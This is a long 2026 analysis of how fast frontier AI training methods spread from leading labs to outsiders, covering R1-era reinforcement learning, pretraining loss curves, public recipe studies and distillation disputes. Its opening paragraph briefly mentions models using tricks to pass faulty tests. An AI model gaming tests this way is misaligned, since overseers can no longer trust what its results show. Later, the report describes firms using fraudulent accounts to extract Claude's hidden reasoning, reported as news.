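R1 could not handle long agent runs or use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, which helps explain R1's modest score on fixing software bugs. The 2026 reports show that Chinese developers have since made a lot of progress in these areas. But a description of a training system leaves out most of what a team learns when the system breaks, such as which tasks have faulty tests or which tricks the model uses to pass them.

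The few public figures suggest that the compute used for reinforcement learning has grown rapidly. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4 per cent as much chip time as its base model's pretraining. Less than a year later, DeepSeek reported that all of V3.2's training after pretraining used more than 10 per cent as much compute as the pretraining itself. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, but gave no figure for either. Anthropic now proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute, and has published a first snapshot of its own allocation. If labs separated pretraining from reinforcement learning in these reports, outsiders would know how much less compute the public experiments use than the labs' own training.

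### GPT-4o and o1

Kaplan's December post offers a useful comparison for judging how far an outsider could fall behind by missing this stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) presents the comparison in figures that combine OpenAI's pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
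| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, which would explain the similar losses.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have recently gained about 15 points a year on its own index, which has a similar scale. By that rough conversion, an outsider who could pretrain as well as OpenAI but did not know how to train a model to reason would have been about a year behind.

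Not all of those 15.5 points come from the algorithm. The comparison includes everything OpenAI did after pretraining, such as choosing better examples and building practice tasks. It also includes the extra computing power o1 uses to work through a problem at length, though GPT-4o could not have made much use of that power without o1's training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much, but not all, of the similar gain from GPT-4o to o3.

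The gap is still large, and it lasted for years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the way OpenAI measured loss may have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it had little suitable text to test on. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is more reliable than relying on the whole curve, because two models built on the same base should have the same loss under any measure.

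DeepSeek's release of R1 removed much of OpenAI's advantage from o1. The step from o1 to o3 added only 6.5 points, yet open-weight models took 286 days after o3's release to match it, or 100 days if a near miss counts. Only the longer figure would be evidence that outsiders find it harder to catch up when a lab scales up a known idea than when it has a new one.

### Why Anthropic sped up a year after OpenAI

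A dispute about Anthropic's recent progress bears on how long even a leading lab takes to make full use of a public idea. nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026, in the running comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the doubling of pace METR found may come from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI.

The argument starts with Epoch AI's finding that the frontier sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had earlier.

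According to nostalgebraist, each company has doubled its pace once. If AI-assisted research had caused a second doubling across the industry, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, and nostalgebraist says it isn't. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to credit them with Anthropic's.

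Epoch AI's scores are consistent with Anthropic catching up. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, scored 149.9, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out 109 days earlier and scored 150.0.

The dates fit this explanation less neatly. Epoch AI places the first speed-up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, although METR's time-horizon data put it in October. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it had some version of the method several months before its pace changed. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took most of a year to scale the method up.

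Mowshowitz reports that METR prefers the rival explanation, in which AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. METR's view deserves to be taken seriously because its evaluators saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but Anthropic's redactions prevent anyone else from checking how strongly those data support it.

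OpenAI's figures cast doubt on METR's view. Grendel1209 points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown by about 900 per cent since July, and that each contributor changed about eight times as many lines of code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too. Counting experiments could miss such an effect, because AI can help researchers choose better experiments even when a shortage of chips limits how many they can run.

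Reinforcement learning cannot explain all of the progress in 2026, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and better reinforcement learning does not directly lower pretraining loss. Anthropic's acceleration may well have begun with its late adoption of reinforcement learning, with AI assistance adding to it later, but we can't separate the two effects using public data.

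If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic needed most of a year to get the full benefit of the method, even with plenty of chips, skilled staff and DeepSeek's paper. A government laboratory starting from the same papers during a pause would probably need at least as long. If METR is right, Anthropic's delay is weak evidence of how fast methods spread, and outsiders' bigger disadvantage is that they lack the labs' best internal models to help with research.

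### How far the case generalises

The R1 case supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a core idea can spread within months of a product launch while much of the engineering around it stays private for years. DAPO had to develop its own fixes two months after R1, and public accounts of long agent runs took about another year to appear.

The core idea was unusually easy to rediscover. The algorithm was already in print, OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as the cause of o1's abilities, and anyone could see that o1 did better when it spent longer on a problem. DeepSeek also had a strong base model and enough chips, and it was willing to publish. A lab that used a new method only on internal models would give outsiders no such clues, and outsiders might not be able to recognise a better way of filtering training text even from a finished product.

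R1 led Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, to expect advanced capabilities to spread by default, because developers can fit them into small models that run on ordinary hardware. He thought this would make limits on chips much less useful. His argument is persuasive for models that already exist, but he accepted that training them still took industrial amounts of computing power, and the unpublished parts of reinforcement learning have grown since he wrote.

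There is also a selection effect, since people know how long this method stayed secret only through DeepSeek's publication. If DeepSeek had rediscovered it and kept quiet, as many companies would have, the lag would have kept growing until someone else published it. Companies may now be keeping other rediscovered methods secret.

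## Pretraining: public recipes against the labs' private progress

Outsiders got clues to OpenAI's reinforcement learning method from o1's behaviour, but when pretraining improves, users notice only a somewhat cleverer model. Until late 2026 outsiders had almost no figures for how fast the labs' pretraining was improving. OpenAI then published pretraining loss figures on 22 November, and Anthropic did the same on 4 December.

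### How to calculate loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss measures how much probability went to the tokens that did come next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*(*x*ᵢ | …) is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given the ones before it. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I", a model might give "really" a probability of 0.10, then "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, is the loss. A better model might give "chocolate" 0.16 without changing the other two probabilities, which would lower the loss to 1.61.

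Computing *e*^−*L* converts the loss back into a typical probability, which is 10 per cent for the first model and 20 per cent for the second. The reciprocal, *e*^*L*, is the perplexity, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

Lorica notes that loss has outlasted most benchmarks as a measure of progress. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but there is always some text a model could predict better. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki makes the stronger claim that most other training methods only harness the intelligence that comes from building a better compressor.

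### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI tested 13 of its base models on a fixed set of files from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the results beside Pachocki's notes on the new abilities that came with each model, beginning with fluent conversation at a score of about 0.99.

| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token |
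|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 0.876 | 42% |
| Newest models (late 2026) | About 0.76 and below | 47% and above |

These small differences compound over a long text. At a loss of 0.76, a typical 20-token line of code is about 20 times as probable as under GPT-4, since *e*^(20 × 0.15) is about 20.

Cotra and Denain, at METR, fitted the data with two straight lines that meet at a break. Loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration is surprising because each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers loss by less than the one before. The ratio is uncertain because the fit uses about a dozen points to estimate four numbers (a level, two slopes and the date of the break). METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how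 one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The earlier progress was also less even than the straight lines suggest. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then stayed flat for a long time except for a drop with GPT-4.5, a larger model. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore took more than a year to return to that loss.

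The acceleration looks milder from other starting points. Loss fell by 0.116 from GPT-4.5's level to 0.76 in about 21 months, or 0.066 a year, three times METR's earlier rate. From GPT-4's level, it fell by 0.15 in 44 months, or 0.041 a year, less than twice that rate. Loss did fall quickly in 2026, but some of the contrast with earlier years exists because loss changed little in those years.

### What could have caused the fall

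Whether the fall should worry an outsider depends on its cause.

| Explanation | What outsiders would lack |
|---|---|
| New training methods | Recent discoveries that may exist only in OpenAI's files |
| Better data | The text itself, as well as the methods for filtering or generating it |
| More compute | Mainly chips |
| AI-assisted research | The internal models that helped, and a fast-growing stock of what they found |
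| Two years of ordinary work arriving at once | Many small improvements, some of which others will have found too |
| A fault in the measurement | Nothing that this curve can reveal |

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the ordinary-work explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in those two years. Its researchers would have kept finding improvements, but without a successful large run to put them in. Once they fixed the problem, the improvements all went into one model, and OpenAI had enough spare chips to follow it with larger runs. Outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months. gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves time for two or so if they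 overlapped.

gw does not claim this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and says METR was wrong to leave it out. That criticism seems fair. The account explains the long flat stretch as well as the fall, and it fits OpenAI's long reliance on the GPT-4o base model. If gw is right, the long-run average of 0.041 a year is a better guide to how fast OpenAI was learning than 0.156 is.

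It is hard to say how much of the fall came from compute, because OpenAI's chart has dates along the bottom. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training operations. Without those, one can only ask how much more compute would have produced the same fall using unchanged methods. Loss usually follows a curve of the form

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is training compute, *A* and α are constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because some of any text is unpredictable. To go from *L*₁ to *L*₂, a developer has to multiply its compute by

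((*L*₁ − *E*) / (*L*₂ − *E*))^(1/α)

Assuming α is 0.15, a typical value for text, the improvement from GPT-4 to 0.76 was equivalent to using about 7 times the compute if *E* for OpenAI's code is 0.3, and about 80 times if it is 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI knows *E*. At the lower value, OpenAI could easily have achieved the whole improvement by adding chips over three and a half years. At the higher value, it may have needed better methods as well.

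Better data could lower this loss without helping much elsewhere. The test text is all code, so a lab that used more code in its training mix would expect to do better on it. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. An outsider with enough chips could also try different proportions, but would lack any private code or synthetic data that OpenAI had added.

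AI-assisted research is a poor explanation for the start of the fall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, and that many of them feel agents are meaningfully speeding up research. But OpenAI says it only reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. Such a system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR puts the break in February, and a base model ready then must have used methods researchers had chosen in 2025. AI could well have contributed to the models of the following autumn.

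Anthropic's progress is some evidence that such help matters. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that this progress roughly doubled in speed while the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up. This counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labour is nearly worthless unless compute grows faster. But it is weak evidence about pretraining, because the index behind METR's estimate also reflects reinforcement learning.

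Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions one possible fault, a change of tokenizer. OpenAI switched from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. With a larger vocabulary, the same text usually makes fewer tokens, and each carries more information. If a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, its total loss is 900. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token.

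Without a correction for the new tokenizer, GPT-4o would therefore look worse than it was. If the new tokenizer cut the number of tokens by just 3 per cent, it would hide an improvement of about 0.027, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. The switch would then account for part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, and the real break would be less sharp. The effect on code is probably small, since the larger vocabulary mainly shortened text in languages other than English. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

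The choice of test text could also skew the results. OpenAI held the test files out of training, but newer models may have trained on other files from the same codebase, or on code in the same style. Those models would then predict the test files better without being better at code in general.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

If base models had suddenly become much better, one might expect the finished models to improve faster too. METR looked for this in Epoch AI's capability index and its own, and found no break in either at the corresponding time. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December in a research note, which METR reviews less closely than its full reports.

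They think models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A base model's loss measures a single step of prediction, but a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on a problem, and most benchmarks allow this. If so, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of those tokens, and its gains in 2026 came more from better prediction. The capability indexes combine both kinds of gain, so they may not show this shift.

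A faulty loss curve would produce the same mismatch, so the lack of a break in capability doesn't strongly support METR's suggestion. But the suggestion fits the contrast between GPT-4o and o1. If it is right, OpenAI's overall lead may not have grown faster in 2026, but more of it now consists of pretraining methods, which are harder for outsiders to infer.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. METR then updated its post to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept declining.

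If a discovery had spread through the whole industry, or AI assistance had arrived everywhere at about the same time, both curves should have bent similarly. A stall and recovery at OpenAI would bend OpenAI's curve more. The comparison favours gw's account for at least part of the fall, though Anthropic's milder acceleration still needs another explanation.

It also suggests that the leading labs have different private pretraining methods. Anthropic found ways to keep lowering its loss during the years when OpenAI's barely moved. An outsider who got all of OpenAI's files on the first day of a pause could still lack some of what Anthropic knows.

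We can roughly compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, because the two companies used different test texts and some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. Code, for example, tends to give a lower loss than a novel because it has strict rules and a lot of repetition. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that tokenizer design and vocabulary size change the loss even when two models have identical capacity. If one company scored 0.80 and the other 0.90, we couldn't tell from those scores which had the better base model. Mowshowitz would at first be content to know each lab's progress relative to its own earlier models.

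### Six years of public recipes

Researchers can study the public side directly, because the recipes and much of the data can be downloaded. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Combining the 2019 recipe with 2025 data shows the effect of better data alone, and combining the 2025 recipe with 2019 data shows the effect of better model design alone.

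The recipes run from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo 2, with improvements to the network's layout, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and the training settings. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, from 2025, is UltraFineWeb, a scrape of a far larger part of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

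Patel and Han compared the results using average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and trained several copies of some models to reduce the noise. They could not use loss because a model tends to predict text best when the text resembles its training data, so any fixed test would have favoured some datasets over others.

Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two hardly depended on each other, as adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The combined gain should therefore be roughly 12 × 3.7, or 44-fold, which is about 1.9-fold a year.

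This is much slower than the sixfold a year that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated for frontier models. The sixfold estimate includes any methods the labs kept private, but it also includes reinforcement learning and covers mostly large models in more recent years, so the difference between 1.9 and 6 does not measure the effect of the labs' private methods.

At a rate of 1.9-fold a year, two years of ordinary pretraining research would be equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute. That is close to Nesov's guess that new pretraining methods in 2026 saved about a factor of three, and it would be consistent with gw's account of what went into Spud. The agreement may easily be luck, since Nesov's figure is a guess and the 1.9-fold rate comes from very small models.

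Compared with the largest of these runs, Marin's Snowball used about 12,000 times as much compute, and a run of 10^26 operations would use ten million times as much. Patel and Han give reasons why such small runs could overstate or understate the gains at larger scale. Careful filtering helps a small model because it can't absorb much, whereas a large model can take in a lot of mediocre text without much harm. A developer that filters too strictly also runs out of text and has to repeat what is left, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. So the 12-fold gain from data may be too high for a frontier model.

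The estimate of a 3.7-fold gain from recipes may be too low. Much of the research on model design aims to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting a bigger network into the chips' memory. FlashAttention, for example, reduces the memory traffic in one of the most computationally demanding parts of the network. Such methods can look almost useless at 10^19 operations, because runs that small don't have these problems.

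A laboratory starting from the published record can download the datasets that produced the largest measured gains. But the methods that matter most at frontier scale barely show up in the experiment's results, and public researchers seldom have the chips to test them. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, which the labs use widely and which could be a large part of their private advantage.

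### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a closer view of how pretraining methods improve. Anyone can try to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 on a public web dataset as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contributors publish their code, so each one can build on the last.

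METR analysed the 77 speedrun records that 36 people submitted between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. For each record, METR judged how deep the idea was and whether its author had invented it for the speedrun, adapted it from existing work or imported it more or less unchanged.

| Source of the idea | Example |
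|---|---|
| Invented for the speedrun | Muon, a new optimizer |
| Adapted | Shortcut connections between distant layers, from a network design called U-net |
| Imported | FlashAttention 3, a ready-made software library |

Most of the speedup came from fairly simple changes. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain to ideas it rated shallow or moderate. If the factors multiply, deeper ideas contributed only the remaining 1.5-fold. One contributor made training 30 per cent faster by moving to a newly released library, and others gained speed by upgrading software or changing a single setting. Deep ideas kept appearing, including one at record 58, so the contestants had not exhausted them early on.

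If frontier pretraining works in a similar way, much of a lab's private advantage may be a long list of small choices. An outsider could rediscover most of them without any great insight, but would need staff and chips to test the many alternatives that don't work. The speedrun understates the resources this takes because METR saw only the successful attempts.

The record times fell at a rate of about 6.5-fold a year, over three times the pace that Patel and Han found. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the contest measures elapsed time, which also falls when software uses the chips better, whereas Patel and Han count operations. Contestants can also tune every choice to one small model and one target, and some of those choices will fail on larger models.

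Some do carry over, such as Muon, which was later used to train two large open-weight models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Closed labs can also adopt public discoveries as soon as they appear, so ideas move in both directions between public and private research. AI agents have also started to contribute. By April 2026 the official history credited them with four records, although some of the ideas may have been in their training data.

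### A test that would give the lag in months

Neither OpenAI's curve nor the public experiments compare public recipes with private ones. Patel and Han compare public methods with older public methods, so they can show how fast published methods improve but not how far they trail the labs' methods. The speedrun has the same limitation. Outsiders can measure the loss of any base model they can download, but they don't have OpenAI's test files or access to the base models behind the labs' products.

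OpenAI could estimate the gap with little compute by running a few downloadable base models on its held-out code. If the best of them had a loss of ℓ, that model's lag behind OpenAI would be the time since OpenAI first reached ℓ. The same test on a fully open model would come closer to measuring the published record, since outsiders know how its developers trained it.

The answer would be very sensitive to small errors in the loss, though. If the loss falls by 0.022 a year, an error of 0.01 changes the lag by five and a half months, and if it falls by 0.156 a year, the same error changes the lag by about three weeks. In December 2026, a public model with a loss of 0.90 would be about two and a half years behind, because OpenAI reached roughly that level with GPT-4o in May 2024. A model at 0.87 might be only about eight months behind. OpenAI's own models would also have an advantage because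 they are more familiar with its style of code.

A fairer test would use many kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a public test of this kind, Paloma, because a low loss on one kind of text may not carry over to others. It measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, including individual programming languages and Reddit forums. Paloma's text has been public for years, so a new version would need text written after every model's training data ended. An independent body could hold the text and send evaluators into the labs to run the base models on it. The body should also divide the total loss by the number of bytes, not tokens, so that the choice of tokenizer makes no difference.

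Even that would mix methods with scale, since a lab could have the lower loss because it had more chips. To separate them, each lab could train new models with its current recipe at, for example, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, while Ai2 or Marin did the same with a fully public one. If the public recipe needed four times as much compute as a lab's to reach the same loss, that lab's private methods and data would be reducing the compute needed by a factor of four at that size. Testing three sizes would show whether the factor grows with scale. The largest of these runs would be slightly smaller than Snowball's, so a leading lab could easily run the experiment.

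The labs would have to reveal how large their advantage is, but not what it consists of. Pachocki accepted a similar disclosure when he published OpenAI's curve, and Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures for pacing AI development. Neither has yet offered to test a public model alongside his own lab's model.

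## How unpublished methods become public, and how fast

Outsiders can get a lab's methods only by reading about them, hiring someone who has used them, stealing them or rediscovering them. They can also train on the answers of a lab's models, which transfers some of the ability without the method. They could not learn which methods they lack by testing a public model alongside the labs' own.

Several things can spread from a lab: an idea, such as rewarding a model only for its final answer; the settings that make the idea work; training data; and tacit skill, which engineers have learned but never written down. Ideas spread most easily and tacit skill least. Much of what leaves a lab reaches only a rival company, which has just as much reason to keep it private.

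### Papers from the leading labs

Until a few years ago, outsiders learned the main methods from the labs' own papers. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 to the companies that first published them. Google's innovations appeared most often and included the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

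The labs were already holding some papers back. Ben Cottier examined these delays in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' 2022 case studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models. He estimated that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper, which came out in May 2020, about four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher, a better model, about nine months earlier than it did. DeepMind had built Gopher by December 2020 but did not make it public until a year later. Both companies seem to have wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model.

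The GPT-3 paper listed the training settings, or hyperparameters, such as how far the weights move at each step. Cottier estimated how much compute this saved anyone copying the model. Finding good settings takes perhaps 16 per cent of a project's compute. Cottier halved that to 8 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 20 per cent, because a team without OpenAI's settings could have started from those of similar models. On a replication costing about $6 million in compute, the saving is roughly $440,000.

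A missing setting may hinder outsiders more in reinforcement learning, where they had fewer rules of thumb. R1's unusual clip setting is a likely example.

Published code helps inexperienced teams most. Cottier guessed that GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, two months, but Meta only two weeks. A new government laboratory would probably be more like EleutherAI than Meta, at least in its first year.

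Replication was slow even after a paper was published. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful copy of GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier found that developers in these years were held back mainly by a lack of compute, and then by a lack of people who knew how to train large models. Ideas and data were much smaller obstacles, because most of the ideas were public and data was cheap by comparison.

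### How the labs came to publish less

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former DeepMind researchers, that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. In 2022 Cottier thought it 70 per cent likely that the top three labs would become more closed, and so far that looks right.

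科学网's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) reports on a study by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues of all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation of over $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the companies' citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

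Those numbers do not cover Google or Meta, which are not start-ups. They also make the start-ups look more secretive than they are, because the study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now prefer to journals. But the posts seldom explain how to train a frontier model. Between 26 October and 6 November 2026, OpenAI's research page listed two new benchmarks, a system for repairing flaws in Linux, an account of how the company monitors its models for misalignment, and results in mathematics. OpenAI's loss curve followed later in November. An outsider could learn a good deal about what OpenAI's models can do from these publications, but very little about how to make one.

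The labs also try to limit what others publish about them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets, and that Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment were part of this wider practice.

The leading labs have little commercial reason to be more open. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told 科学网 that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company usually gains little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer after publishing it in 2017, and according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, nobody has paid Google for it.

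### Technical reports from open developers

Open-weight developers now publish much of what the leading labs no longer publish. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and by the end of the month had released the weights, a technical report and software for running agents at scale. Moonshot claims that the new architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). If methods improve sixfold a year, a 2.5-fold gain equals about six months of progress. The measure is Moonshot's own, but anyone with enough chips can check it.

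This report came out only about two weeks after the launch. But Moonshot had already been using the architecture before the launch, because it must have settled on a design before it started the training run.

Such reports describe ideas and architecture well, and often settings too, but rarely data. They may also reveal a closed lab's secret method without anyone outside that lab knowing. For example, if Moonshot rediscovered a method OpenAI had been using since 2025 and described it in a report, only OpenAI would know that its own method had become public.

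### People who change employers

Tacit skill spreads mostly when the people who have it change jobs. In early 2021 a group of OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark, who had all co-written the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic may have matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of that year, about six months after it started. That date is an outsider's guess, but if it is roughly right, people who had already built GPT-3 rebuilt it nearly a year before Meta reproduced it from the paper. EleutherAI, which had far less money, never reproduced it.

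Rethink Priorities also estimated how far skill could replace computing power. With a compute budget of about $2 million, a team trying to copy GPT-3 would have needed the staff and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs, and about four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough. So the best people and equipment could make up for a budget roughly five times smaller, though the ranges around both figures are wide.

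Employers can slow the spread of methods by researchers who change jobs, but they can't stop it. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain. California, where most of the leading labs are based, generally doesn't enforce such clauses. Its trade secret law forbids people to take files or disclose secrets to a new employer, but a researcher who knows that an approach failed is unlikely to spend six months trying it again.

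The public sees little of this directly. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, a second company gained knowledge of OpenAI's methods, but Anthropic did not publish a recipe for its early models or release their weights. The move also increased the number of people who might later talk, publish or join an open project.

### Distillation from models on sale

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

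By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
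| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. The companies mostly wanted Claude's written reasoning, which Anthropic normally hides or summarizes, and some of their attempts to extract it succeeded. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not on general sale.

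The same month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had done so (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

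China's commerce ministry called the advisory's claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and that labs routinely distil their own models, but it objects to fake accounts and copying without permission.

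In July, a White House official said that Moonshot had drawn on Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, disputed this, pointing out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and launch a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

The joke is only a fair argument. Fable 5 first went on sale in June, before Anthropic suspended it for several weeks, so Moonshot could have had slightly longer than fifteen days. Fifteen days is far too short to train a model from scratch, but it may be enough to fine-tune one that is nearly finished. Moonshot could also have spent months collecting answers from older Claude models.

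The accusers have published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers made a similar complaint about the lack of evidence in July. The agencies' advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released the original R1 and V3 before Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

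Large-scale copying very probably happened, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all describe it and Anthropic's account is detailed. It is much less certain that copying is the core of Chinese AI development. The count of exchanges shows how much a company collected but not how much its model improved as a result. ByteDance and Tsinghua's DAPO project got strong reasoning results by rewarding correct answers, without a stronger model to imitate, and Kimi K3 has a new architecture that nobody could have worked out from Claude's answers. The Decoder notes that K3's weak hacking and mathematics scores might point to distillation, but weaker training in those areas would explain them just as well.

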